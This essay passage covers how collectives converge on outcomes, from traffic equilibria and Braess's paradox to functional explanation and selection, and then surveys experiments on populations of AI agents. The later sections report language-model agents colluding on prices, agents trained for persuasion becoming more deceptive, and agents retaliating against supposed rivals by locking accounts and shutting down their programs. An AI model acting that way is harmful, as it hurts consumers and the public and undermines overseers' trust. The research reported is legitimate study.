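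The villagers of Törbel fail this stricter test because their target was a written rule. The slaveholding families mostly fail it too, because although they lost the people they had enslaved, most kept title to their land, and everybody knew which families had been important.

The Chinese case is stronger, since the old elite lost its land along with any legal claim to it. The Communist Party recorded the old order in class labels, which it gave to families and which children inherited, but for decades it used those labels to hold the former elite back. Alesina and colleagues found signs that families passed on skills and values, and that ties between relatives survived. These helped families rise again, though no family had a plan of the old society.

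Japan's cities are harder to judge. Fire destroyed houses but did not cancel anyone's claim to the land, and most refugees remembered where they had lived. No document set out the relative sizes of 303 cities as something to restore, but if every family goes back to its own plot, the old ranking reappears as a by-product. The records therefore contained pieces of the target, but not a plan for the whole.

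The match between Yayoi settlements and modern population partly avoids this problem, since nobody today lives in a region because of a land deed from AD 300. However, people have lived in these regions ever since, and each generation may have settled where the last one left fields and roads. A better test would be a city that kept its location but lost its people, laws and landowners. Breslau, which passed from Germany to Poland in 1945, comes close. Almost all its German residents had to leave, yet as Wrocław it is again one of the largest cities in its country. A proper study would need many such cities, including ones that never recovered.

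The German air hub shows that a record of the past isn't sufficient for a return either. Everyone knew that Berlin had once been the centre of German aviation, and it even became the capital again, but airlines had little to gain from moving back.

The first stage of the experiment with Centola's groups is the clearest case. When the game began, no name was standard and nobody was trying to establish one, yet all ten groups reached agreement. One could specify agreement as the target in advance, but not the particular name a group would agree on. Once a group had agreed, every member remembered the convention, so the target was in all the parts, like the DNA in a tree.

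Counting only survivors makes some of these recoveries look more complete than they were. Davis and Weinstein avoided this by choosing cities by their size in 1925, so a city that never recovered would still have counted. Ager and colleagues could include only men who survived the war and whom they could find in a later census, about a fifth of the total. The men they found had been somewhat richer in 1860 than those they didn't, and the researchers adjusted their results for this.

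In China, a modern survey can't include the family lines of landlords who died childless in the violence, and it misses families who fled to Taiwan or Hong Kong. These families might have done better or worse than those who stayed, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Ostrom chose Törbel because its rules had lasted, although she also described fisheries and irrigation schemes where cooperation failed. Lists of countries that recovered from wars also tend to leave out the states that didn't survive, because a state that ceases to exist, as Prussia did, stops publishing statistics.

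## Where the target comes from when no part holds it

The strangers in Centola's experiment agreed on a name that nobody had set out to establish, and prices in Smith's classroom settled near a number that no student knew. Something still has to determine where a collective like this ends up. There are five main candidates:

- **Fragments held by the parts**, such as the most each buyer would pay or the plot each family owns.
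- **Rules of interaction**, such as the way an auction turns offers into trades.
- **Outside constraints**, such as climate, terrain or the layout of roads.
- **Selection among collectives**, in which some firms or societies survive and others don't.
- **Connections shaped by past states**, such as trade routes that grew because people once used them.

We can test whether one of these is a source of the target by changing it, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the collective settles somewhere else. By this test, budgets are a source of the target in a Fisher market, as are trading rules in Scarf's economy and food in Goldford's bacterial cultures.

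When Gode and Sunder replaced human traders with programs that bid at random, the goods still went to nearly the right traders, so this target did not come from the traders' intelligence.

The test doesn't measure how much each factor contributes. Prices in a Fisher market depend on both budgets and tastes, and their shares can't be separated any more than a rectangle's area can be divided between its width and its height. The size of the change also matters, because a small change may have no effect where a larger one would. Road traffic illustrates both points well, since one can write down every road and every driver's aim and calculate the result.

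### What drivers jointly minimize

Easley and Kleinberg (2012), in *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory*, describe 4,000 drivers going from the same start to the same end through either town A or town B. The road from the start to A takes x/100 minutes when x drivers use it, and the road from A to the end always takes 45 minutes. On the other route, the road from the start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to the end takes x/100 minutes.

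If 2,000 drivers choose each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If 2,100 chose the route through A, they would need 66 minutes and the others 64, so some drivers on A's route would have a reason to switch.

If the government then builds a link from A to B that takes no time, a driver who reaches A can cross to B and finish the trip in 20 + 20.01 = 40.01 minutes. Other drivers notice and switch, until all 4,000 take this route. Each crowded road then takes 40 minutes, so every trip takes 80. No driver can save time by switching alone, because either of the old routes would now take 85. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described this effect, known as Braess's paradox, in 1968.

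No driver wants an 80-minute trip, but the traffic tends towards it from any starting arrangement. The reason is a potential function that the American economist Robert Rosenthal published in 1973. For each road r, add up the time it would take with one driver on it, with two, and so on up to the actual number nᵣ:

φ = Σᵣ [tᵣ(1) + tᵣ(2) + … + tᵣ(nᵣ)]

Here tᵣ(k) is the travel time on road r when k drivers use it. Wolitzky (2022), in *Network Traffic, Congestion, and Potential Games*, explains φ as the total delay if drivers joined each road one at a time and each was slowed only by those already on it.

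When a driver leaves a road, that road's sum loses its last term, which is the time the driver was spending there, and when a driver joins a road, its sum gains a term equal to the time the driver will spend on it. A switch that saves someone ten minutes therefore lowers φ by ten minutes. As long as drivers switch only to save time, every switch lowers φ. There are a finite number of ways to assign 4,000 drivers to routes, so the switching must eventually stop, at an assignment where nobody can save time by changing route.

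| | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Each trip (minutes) | 65 | 80 |
| Potential φ | 220,020 | 160,040 |
| Total driving time (driver-minutes) | 260,000 | 320,000 |

Together the drivers minimize a quantity that none of them wants to minimize, while the total time they spend driving goes up.

φ and total driving time change by different amounts because φ leaves out the delay that drivers cause one another. The first driver to cross the link saves 24.99 minutes, and φ falls by the same amount. But that driver also adds a hundredth of a minute to the trips of 2,000 others on the road from B, or 20 minutes in all, so total driving time falls by only 4.99 minutes. As more drivers cross, the delay each one adds for others comes to exceed the time that driver saves. Total driving time is lowest, at 258,750 driver-minutes, when 500 drivers use the link, and it rises when more do.

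One source of the target is an outside constraint, the layout of the roads. Opening the link changes only that layout, and the target moves. Another source is the drivers' aims. If each driver tried to reduce everybody's total driving time instead of their own, they would stop switching with about 500 of them on the link.

### Which collectives have a potential

In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the name "potential game" to any situation like this one. In a potential game, a single function φ changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes their choice:

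uᵢ(new) − uᵢ(old) = φ(new) − φ(old)

Here uᵢ is the payoff of the player i who makes the change. φ rises as people improve their positions when the game is described in payoffs, and falls when it is described in travel times.

They also gave a way to check whether a potential exists. If one player switches strategies, then a second does, and then each switches back in the same order, everybody ends up where they started. If a potential φ exists, it must then have its old value, so the gains and losses that each switch brought to the player making it must add up to zero. If they add up to zero for every such round trip, the game has a potential.

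Matching pennies fails this check. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins £1 from the second if the sides match and loses £1 if they differ. Whoever is losing can gain £2 by turning their coin over. After four such turns, both coins are back where they began, but the gains from those turns total £8, so no potential exists. Players who keep responding to each other cycle for ever, much as prices do in Scarf's economy. Wolitzky notes that most games have no potential, so traffic is an unusually favourable case.

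A potential guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is a good one. If the delay on every road rises in a straight line with traffic, total driving time at equilibrium is at most four-thirds of the minimum possible. In the example with the link, it is about 1.24 times the minimum.

No such limit exists for roads that jam suddenly. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes x¹⁰⁰⁰ hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. If 99 per cent take the second road, their trip takes almost no time, and the average trip for all drivers is about 36 seconds. But the second road is never slower than the first, so the remaining drivers join it too, and then everyone's trip takes an hour.

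It is less certain how often real roads behave like Braess's example. Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed an expressway, but other things may have changed at the same time. Wolitzky calls the evidence for real cases mostly anecdotal. One well-known simulation suggests that closing Main Street in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would shorten trips to Boston, but that result depends on its assumptions about how drivers choose routes.

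### Moving the target with a toll

A city that doesn't want to close the link can charge for it. A toll changes only a rule, leaving the roads and the drivers' aims as they were. The table shows where traffic settles at different tolls, with each toll expressed as the number of minutes a driver would give up to avoid paying it. The last column counts only time on the road.

| Toll on the link (minutes) | Drivers using the link | Average driving time (minutes) |
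|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 80 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 80 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 72.5 |
| 15 | 2,000 | 67.5 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 65 |
| 22.5 | 500 | 64.7 |
| 25 | 0 | 65 |

With a toll of 25, a driver considering the link compares 20 + 20.01 + 25 = 65.01 with 65 and stays on the old route, so trips take 65 minutes again. The traffic is retargetable in Flint's sense, because changing only the toll moves the target and drivers still converge on it.

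A city that tried only a 5-minute toll would see no effect and might conclude that tolls don't influence where traffic settles. A toll has an effect only when it is large enough to make some drivers prefer the old routes, and every increase between 5 and 25 minutes moves the target.

The best toll is 22.5 minutes. Wolitzky's general rule is to charge drivers on each road for the delay that one more driver causes the others, calculated at the routing that minimizes total time. Here that is 22.5 minutes on each of the two crowded roads. Every driver uses at least one of these roads, and only those who cross the link use both, so charging 22.5 minutes on the link alone has the same effect. The city can share out the money without changing anyone's route, provided each driver gets the same amount whichever way they go.

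However, whoever sets this toll has to know the best routing. The drivers still reach the target through their own choices, but a central office now holds part of the information that determines it.

### Whether a benefit can explain an institution

People explain institutions by their benefits, though nobody would claim that the 80-minute trip exists because it is good for drivers. They say that religion exists because it holds societies together, or that unemployment exists because it keeps wages down. If such explanations are right, the benefit keeps the target in place.

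The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster objected that an institution's benefit explains nothing unless it somehow keeps the institution going. In the early 1980s he set out conditions for this kind of explanation. The institution must produce a benefit for some group, the benefit must be unintended, and the group must not realize that the institution produces it. The benefit must also maintain the institution through a causal loop that includes the group. Elster thought that social scientists often assumed this loop existed once they had established the benefit.

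Elster criticised the claim that when wages rise, inventors produce labour-saving machines because this serves the interests of capital. If many firms buy such machines, demand for labour falls and wages stop rising, so employers as a class do benefit. But capital is a large number of individual employers, not "a collective actor with eyes that see and hands that move", as Elster put it in a 1986 essay on Marxism and functionalism. A single firm's choice of machine hardly affects the general level of wages, so the claim needs to explain why each firm would choose the machine that benefits them all.

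The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought this demanded too much. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History*, Cohen (1978) considers an industry in which small workshops give way to large factories. If production grows in scale where a larger scale would cut costs, and not elsewhere, we can reasonably conclude that it grows because this cuts costs, even if we don't know whether managers planned the growth or small firms went bankrupt. Likewise, someone who doesn't know that burning needs oxygen can still be sure that a match lit because they struck it. Cohen relied on what he called consequence laws, which state that whenever a change would have a certain effect, the change takes place. He kept this position in his 1982 reply to Elster.

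Cohen agreed that a benefit alone is not enough to explain why something exists. He imagines a prophet visiting ten communities that have no religion and are close to falling apart. One community converts because its members like the prophet's looks, and the other nine perish. The surviving community does need its religion, but that need doesn't explain why it has one.

But the need for religion explains more than Cohen allows. A visitor who arrived later would find a religion in every surviving community, because communities without one have disappeared. So the need can explain which communities exist, even though it doesn't explain why any of them converted.

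By 1986 Elster had accepted Cohen's argument in principle but not in practice. Historians rarely have enough cases to establish a consequence law. The rise of capitalism, for example, seems to be the only instance of the law that is supposed to explain it. Historians also have difficulty determining when an institution became the best one available. Elster thought researchers would learn more by looking for the mechanism than by collecting further instances.

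Even a perfect record of instances could mislead. The historian Paul Veyne argued that people in classical antiquity accepted their rulers because they made their peace with what they could not change, not because they were manipulated. This resignation appeared in very unequal societies, where it was useful to the rulers. But severe inequality may have both caused the resignation and made it useful. To test whether the benefit to rulers explains the resignation, one would have to remove the benefit and leave the inequality, for instance by comparing rulers who had so many soldiers that they didn't need willing subjects with rulers who had few. If people under both were equally resigned, the benefit was not the cause.

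Elster also gives an example of a complete loop. When talented people can rise into the ruling class, the regime becomes more prosperous. Prosperity creates openings for others and makes the regime seem legitimate, so people hope to rise instead of planning a revolution. Their ambition and the new openings lead to more social mobility. A researcher who had established only that mobility occurs where it would bring prosperity could improve the explanation by establishing one link at a time. Elster and Cohen are fairly close on this point, and they differ mostly about how much confidence is reasonable before all the links are established.

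### Benefits on standby

The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed in 1996 that the loop need not be operating in normal times. Suppose the members of a golf club play because they enjoy golf, and also meet useful business contacts there but rarely think about it. The contacts don't explain why they joined or why they come every Saturday. But if the club doubles its fees, members may ask whether it is worth the money, remember the contacts, and stay. Pettit called this virtual selection. The benefit explains why the club would survive a threat, even if no threat ever comes.

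This fits Flint's test unusually well, because the test is also about what happens after a disturbance. It also meets Elster's demand, since one can describe each step by which the contacts would keep the club going. But nobody can observe the loop while it is dormant. An economist could test for one by finding clubs that had lost their business members for unrelated reasons and checking whether a rise in fees emptied them faster than other clubs.

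*Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control* (Hindriks, 2021) describes how Pettit applied the idea to institutions in general. On Pettit's account, rules explain why people keep behaving in regular ways, while self-interest explains why the behaviour survives shocks. Hindriks doubts that the evidence supports separating the two so neatly. Törbel may be a counterexample. Its villagers had a rule against overgrazing, but the official who enforced it kept half of every fine, so self-interest affected behaviour on ordinary days as well as during shocks.

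### Selection among firms and societies

Bankruptcy is one feedback loop that could work without anybody understanding it. If firms with wasteful habits close more often, the remaining firms will tend to be efficient, even if none of their managers can say what their firm is doing right.

How far this goes depends on where new firms get their habits. Suppose half the firms in an industry follow a good practice. Each year 5 per cent of these firms and 10 per cent of the others close, and a new firm replaces each one.

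- If new firms choose at random, the share with the good practice rises from a half to two-thirds and stops there. At that point equal numbers of good and bad firms close each year, and equal numbers replace them.
- If new firms copy a randomly chosen existing firm exactly, the share keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay that compares markets with other methods of optimization, argues that real firms are closer to the random case. Evolution requires variation, selection and replication, and the essay maintains that firms have only the first two. A bacterium produces a near-perfect copy of itself, but a company may fail to pass on to a subsidiary whatever made it successful. If companies could clone themselves, the descendants of the most efficient one would by now dominate many industries. Instead, large differences in efficiency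 between firms persist for years. Bankruptcy is also a crude signal, because a firm makes millions of decisions and its closure doesn't show which were bad.

The argument is persuasive about whole firms but less so about single practices. A company can copy a rival's stock-control system without copying the rest of the rival's business, and if the system saves money, it may spread through an industry even if few firms close.

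*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* raises similar doubts about cultures. Large cultures seldom die out, and when one does, the cause usually has little to do with most of its thousands of customs. Customs also change faster than cultures replace one another. Selection might still improve farming, where a bad method soon causes a poor harvest, but the essay finds little evidence that it improved traditional remedies for snakebite.

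Selection might also accumulate improvements without copying. Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that reproduction within a population is just one way for this to happen. Arthur's cases include very long-lived clonal organisms and holobionts, which are animals or plants together with the microbes that live in them. On this view, improvements accumulate because some patterns persist and later changes build on them. A single isolated country could then adapt without rivals if its people kept the laws that worked, dropped those that didn't, and built new ones on what remained.

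Arthur adds that being able to construct such an explanation doesn't make it correct. A group of animals may have long legs only because they all descend from a long-legged founder. Likewise, a country may have a particular court system only because it inherited it from its former rulers.

Elster raised the further problem that the target of selection moves. Societies change faster than institutions adapt to them, so he thought institutions rarely come close to equilibrium. Selection favours only what succeeds under present conditions, and those conditions may have gone by the time an institution has spread.

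Changing what determines survival would show how much selection contributes. Suppose a government began to rescue every failing firm in some industries. If firms' habits there stayed as efficient as in industries without rescues, then bankruptcy had not made those habits efficient.

### Connections that change with use

In all these cases, something fixed the target in advance or removed the collectives that missed it. Richard Watson, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and several co-authors have argued since 2011 that a single collective can also improve its own target through experience. Its parts need only be selfish and able to adjust their connections with one another.

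In a small example, two valleys each contain three villages, and every village holds its market on either Saturday or Sunday. Villagers want their market on the same day as the villages they trade with. Trade has a strength of 1 between villages in the same valley and 0.1 between villages in different valleys. The villages review their choices one at a time in random order, and each picks the day that suits more of its trade.

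Everyone is best off if all six markets are on the same day. But if one valley has settled on Saturday and the other on Sunday, no village will switch, because it would gain 0.3 in trade from matching days and lose 2. If the villages choose their first days by coin toss, they end up with this split one time in eight.

Now suppose the connections change slowly. Whenever the market days have settled, trade between villages that share a day grows by 0.01, and trade between villages that don't falls by 0.01. Each of these changes makes those villages slightly better off. Every so often a war or an epidemic scrambles all the market days, and the villages start again.

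Villages in the same valley always end up on the same day, so their trade grows after every round. Trade between the valleys grows in seven rounds out of eight and shrinks in the other, for an average gain of 0.0075 per round. After about 680 rounds, trade within a valley has reached 7.8 and trade between valleys about 5.2. A village in a split region now has 2 × 7.8 = 15.6 worth of trade on its own valley's day and 3 × 5.2 = 15.6 on the other. After any further growth, the split can't last, and every scramble ends with all six markets on the same day. This is the better outcome even by the original trade figures, although no village was aiming for it.

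The rule for changing connections resembles the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that links between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active together. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield showed that a network of simple units with such links can store patterns as attractors, and that it has a potential function if every link is equally strong in both directions. Watson, Rob Mills and Christopher Buckley pointed out in 2011 that self-interested agents who can adjust how much others affect them will change their connections in the way Hebb described. The network then forms a memory of the states it has settled into before.

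More surprisingly, large networks with many conflicting connections learned in the simulations to reach states that were better, judged by the original connections, than those they had usually found, including some they had never visited. This was possible because good states tend to share parts. If one pair of villages usually ends up on the same day and another pair usually doesn't, the connections record both patterns, and the network can later combine them in a new arrangement.

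In 2024 Buckley, Watson and colleagues extended the idea to physical systems and called it natural induction. They simulated networks whose connections behaved like springs that slowly give way under strain. After many disturbances, these networks settled into states of unusually low energy, measured with the original springs. In 2025 Watson and others argued that natural induction may contribute to biological evolution alongside natural selection. Vanessa Kosoy found learning missing from Flint's definition, but if something similar to natural induction happens in markets or ecosystems, they may learn more than she supposed.

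The process works only if the collective has time to settle between disturbances, the disturbances are varied enough to lead it to many different resting states, and the connections change slowly. If trade in the two valleys changed by 1 each round instead of 0.01, and the first round happened to end in a split, trade between the valleys would fall from 0.1 to −0.9. Each village would then gain by avoiding the other valley's day, and seven out of eight later scrambles would also end in a split, unless further rounds happened to reverse the change.

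Watson's networks also mostly have connections of equal strength in both directions, while a shop usually matters less to a supermarket chain than the chain does to the shop. The evidence comes mainly from simulations. To test this in a real collective, one would restore the old connections, leave everything else in place, and see whether the old mistakes returned. Something like this may happen when a new government cancels its predecessor's trade agreements, although it usually changes many other things too.

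### Direction from a larger structure

Daniel McShea, a palaeobiologist at Duke University, thinks goal-directed things always get their direction from outside themselves. In work partly written with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock, he describes such things as returning to their course after a disturbance and finding that course from many different starting points. These two properties are close to Flint's conditions. McShea also claims that anything with these properties moves inside a larger structure, which he calls a field, and that the field directs it.

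A bacterium swimming towards food is a simple case. The concentration of food varies over distances much greater than the length of the bacterium. If the bacterium is knocked off course, it is still surrounded by the same differences in concentration, so it turns back towards the food. If the food moves, the bacterium ends up somewhere else. A torpedo that homes in on the noise of a ship works in a similar way.

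McShea's account fits many collectives. A road network surrounds the drivers, and adding one link moved the same drivers to a different equilibrium. Climate surrounds a forest, and Clements expected it to determine the climax. The account also explains how a collective can have a target that none of its parts contains, because it locates the target outside the parts.

Scarf's economy is harder to fit into McShea's account. With the same goods and the same auction, prices converged or circled depending on what each trader owned at the start, and those holdings belong to the parts. McShea could fairly answer that the prices are what moves, and that the traders and their holdings are the structure around them. But then almost anything can count as the enclosing structure if we choose a different thing to call enclosed. The naming game poses a different problem. Its enclosing structure was a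 rule that paid people for matching. The rule explains why each group reached agreement, but it was the same for all ten groups, so it can't explain which name a group chose.

Many enclosing structures are partly made by the things inside them. Plants build up the soil that determines which plants grow next, and the villages made the trade routes that later kept their market days coordinated. McShea's view is most useful when the structure changes much more slowly than the things inside it, as climate usually does compared with a forest. On any given morning, drivers can't change a toll, and it determines where traffic settles. But they also vote for the council that sets the toll, so over several elections they help determine it.

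## What populations of AI agents converge on

Experimenters can easily change an AI agent's aims or replay a group's history, which they can't do with a driver or a village. An agent's instructions and memories are text, so an experimenter can stop a run, change one sentence and restart it from the same point. Since 2023, researchers have done this with groups of language models that agree on names, set prices and trade. Models change quickly, so results from GPT-4 and Llama models can't be assumed to hold for newer ones unless someone has repeated the experiments.

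### Copies of one model

In most of these experiments, every agent is a copy of the same model with the same training, so the agents may all do the same thing without influencing one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. Agents that could write a story about anything kept submitting one called "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity flooded it with programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

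None of this requires feedback between agents. If each copy has a 60 per cent chance of picking a certain name, about 18 out of 30 will pick it even if they never interact. Such a group is more like Flint's tree, in which every cell carries the same DNA, than like a market.

A researcher can check for shared habits by asking each agent for its choice before it interacts with any others, by hiding the other agents' choices, or by mixing agents built on different models. If the outcome stays the same, the agents could probably have reached it without interacting.

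### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a game much like the one Centola ran with people. The software paired 24 agents at random, and each agent chose a letter from a list of ten. Agents were told to maximize their own points, gaining 100 if they matched their partner and losing 50 if they didn't. They could see their last five encounters but were not told that they belonged to a larger group. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old.

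Matches were rare at first, but all four models produced populations that agreed on a single letter. Groups of 200 agents managed it too.

Preferences that agents share from the start explain some of the results. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, which most agents also chose when they had no memory of earlier games. With the ten-letter list, which left out A, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 had no detectable favourite in their first game, but their populations still settled on some letters much more often than others.

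A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this can happen. In the first encounter, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 51 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from half. After that they nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't. The biggest difference between the two letters came after two mismatches in a row:

- Agents that had played M and then Q, and had just met a partner using M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time.
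- In the mirror-image case, where the latest partner had used Q, agents chose Q only 45 per cent of the time.

By the third encounter, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time overall. Matches on M became more common as more agents used it, so the small difference grew until the population agreed on M.

This doesn't fully remove the problem of shared training, because every copy has the same lean towards M after two mismatches. But testing fresh agents one at a time would not have revealed that lean.

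Ashery and his co-authors then started populations in full agreement and added committed agents, which always used the other letter. In Centola's human groups, about a quarter of the members had to keep using a new name before everyone switched to it. The threshold for the AI agents depended on the model and the letter, and ranged from 2 per cent in one case with Llama 3, a single agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent in one case with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations that began in agreement on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any committed agents. Young's model of gold and silver money predicts such a switch, but only over a very long period.

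Random pairing makes agreement easier because it stops groups of neighbours from settling on their own name. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), agents interacted over networks instead. Half the runs were down to three or fewer names within roughly 200 rounds, but only a minority had reached a single name by then. The villages in two valleys got stuck on different market days in much the same way.

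Even full agreement may not be a social norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers often treat matching behaviour as proof of a norm, although norms depend on what people expect of one another. An agent that plays M because it expects its partner to play M looks just like one that plays M out of habit. An experimenter could distinguish them by telling each agent that its next partner comes from a group that uses Q.

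### Sellers that keep prices high

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent's instructions put its own firm's long-run profit first and did not suggest cooperating or avoiding price wars. Each agent received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. It was not told that its rival was also a computer program.

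The firms sold similar but not identical products. If a unit costs 1 to make, the equations for demand in this market imply the following profits:

| Prices | Firm A's profit per period | Firm B's profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist owning both would set | 34 | 34 |
| A cuts its price to 1.66 while B stays at 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

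Firm A gains 7 by undercutting for one period, but it loses 12 in every later period if the cut sets off a price war that lowers both firms' prices to 1.47.

Prices typically ended well above the competitive level. They were highest when the instructions merely repeated the importance of profit, and sometimes exceeded even the monopoly price. They were lower when the instructions mentioned that a firm usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. Fish and colleagues ran these experiments in December 2023 and January 2024, and have since found similar results with GPT-5.2.

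They also tested whether worries about price wars kept prices up. They went back to early points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had in the original run. This is good evidence that the notes affect prices, although a note an agent wrote itself may have less influence than one that replaces all its other notes.

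Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues studied a more competitive market in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026). Two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer, so economic theory predicts prices close to cost. The researchers compared two ways of setting up the agents, using current models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

In the first set-up, an agent named a price every period after reading the full history, including its rival's prices. Its instructions emphasized profit, as in the earlier study. Pairs of these agents kept prices high, which left customers only 15 per cent of the total gains from trade.

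In the second, an agent saw a summary of its own results but not its rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 periods it chose probabilities for its prices, and the software drew prices from them until the next update. Its instructions were neutral and didn't ask it to coordinate on high prices. Prices started high and quickly fell to near cost, leaving customers with 95 per cent of the gains.

Bichler and colleagues changed these features one at a time in a market like the one Fish and colleagues had used. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, as did summarizing the history. Hiding the rival's price should have had no effect if the copies had only shared a favourite price, but shared habits could still account for some of the remaining excess.

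With more than two sellers, results depended on chance events. Three agents of the first kind repeatedly pushed the price down towards cost and then raised it again. Four such agents also undercut one another at first, but from period 74 on they all charged the highest price allowed. Each setup was run only once, so these results don't show that a fourth competitor raises prices.

Anthropic ran a similar game with three to eight AI agents as sellers, each trying to maximize its own profit. The agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they read a public listings board and matched each other's prices to the penny.

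### Buyers and sellers in one market

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Vernon Smith's ordinary double auction with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each agent knew the market's rules, the offers so far and its own value or cost, and was told to maximize its profit. As in Smith's classroom, nobody told the traders that the equilibrium price was $2. The table gives averages over ten runs for each model, next to results from Smith's single session. Price spread measures how far individual trades were from $2, as a percentage of that price.

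| Traders | Average price, round 1 | Average price, round 5 | Price spread, round 1 | Price spread, round 5 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.33 | $2.13 | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.00 | $1.82 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.94 | $2.24 | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |
| Smith's students | $1.80 | $2.03 | 11.8% | 3.5% | not reported |

Only the smallest model moved steadily towards equilibrium. The GPT-5.4 agents were too reluctant to accept offers. They improved on one another's offers a cent at a time, and rounds often reached the 300-turn limit before they had made many trades. A higher limit might have allowed more trades, though Struski and colleagues reasonably count slowness as a failing in itself.

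In the first round, the GPT-5.4 agents traded at an average price of exactly $2 but made only 47 per cent of the possible gains. Gode and Sunder's random bidders made nearly all the possible gains, though their prices were erratic. The comparison is rough because their auction cancelled old offers after every trade, but it suggests that more capable traders don't necessarily make a market more efficient.

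These results also make collusion harder to identify. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents in a similar auction. Struski and colleagues criticize it for treating high prices and one-cent price cuts as signs of collusion, because their own agents produced both patterns without clear signs of cooperation. High prices are evidence of collusion only if agents that aren't colluding would reach the competitive price. This objection is weaker against the pricing experiments, where hiding a rival's price lowered prices.

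In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents acted for customers and others for businesses. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant that served certain dishes and had free parking. It could search, ask questions, receive proposals and pay.

The best models of the time came close to maximizing customers' benefit, but only when the search was ideal, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. A delayed message could therefore send a customer to a different restaurant, so customers' needs don't fully determine who trades with whom. Foley made a similar point about the order of early trades.

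### Rivals for an audience

Selection can also move a population's target without any agent intending it. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models had instructions to stay truthful. They became more persuasive but also less honest:

| Setting | Gain | Change in honesty |
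|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The last figure is a relative increase, so it could mean a small change from a low starting point. The audiences were also simulated, and real customers might punish a seller who lied to them. But the experiment supplies the kind of mechanism Elster asked for, because training strengthens whatever the audience rewards, including deception if it sometimes wins approval.

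Agents with conflicting instructions can also reach an outcome that none of them was aiming for. Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Agents often assumed that the others were sabotaging their work and retaliated by locking accounts or repeatedly shutting down rival programs. The instructions were the same in every run, so differences in how the runs ended came from the models. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled.

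### Whether a group is more than its parts

A population of agents could converge on a state without having any structure as a group. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl proposed checking for such structure by measuring how much better one can predict what a group does next from several agents together than from each agent separately. Suppose a group succeeds when exactly one of two agents changes its guess and fails otherwise, and each agent independently changes its guess half the time. We can then predict whether the group will succeed by watching both agents, but we can't do better than chance by watching only one.

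Riedl tested groups of AI agents whose guesses had to add up to a hidden number. The agents couldn't talk to each other and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. With no further instructions, the groups showed some joint structure over time but little useful coordination. Agents given different personalities behaved in consistently different ways, but their guesses complemented one another in a way that served the goal only when they were also told to think about what the others might do.

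The test is useful because it doesn't count identical behaviour as coordination. If ten copies all raise their guesses by five, they may overshoot and then all come down together, whereas a coordinated group would divide the change among its members. But the coordination in Riedl's experiment depended on a sentence in the instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence that coordination arises by itself.

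A group of agents can also choose worse than a single agent that has all the group's information. In an experiment by Anthropic, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups built on other models only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Knowledge was spread across the group, as it is across Hayek's market, but discussion often failed to combine it.

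### Applying the four questions

The four questions from the start ask for the variables, a target named in advance, the disturbances a collective recovers from, and whether its target stays put. They give different verdicts on these populations:

| Population and variable | Target one could name in advance | Disturbance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
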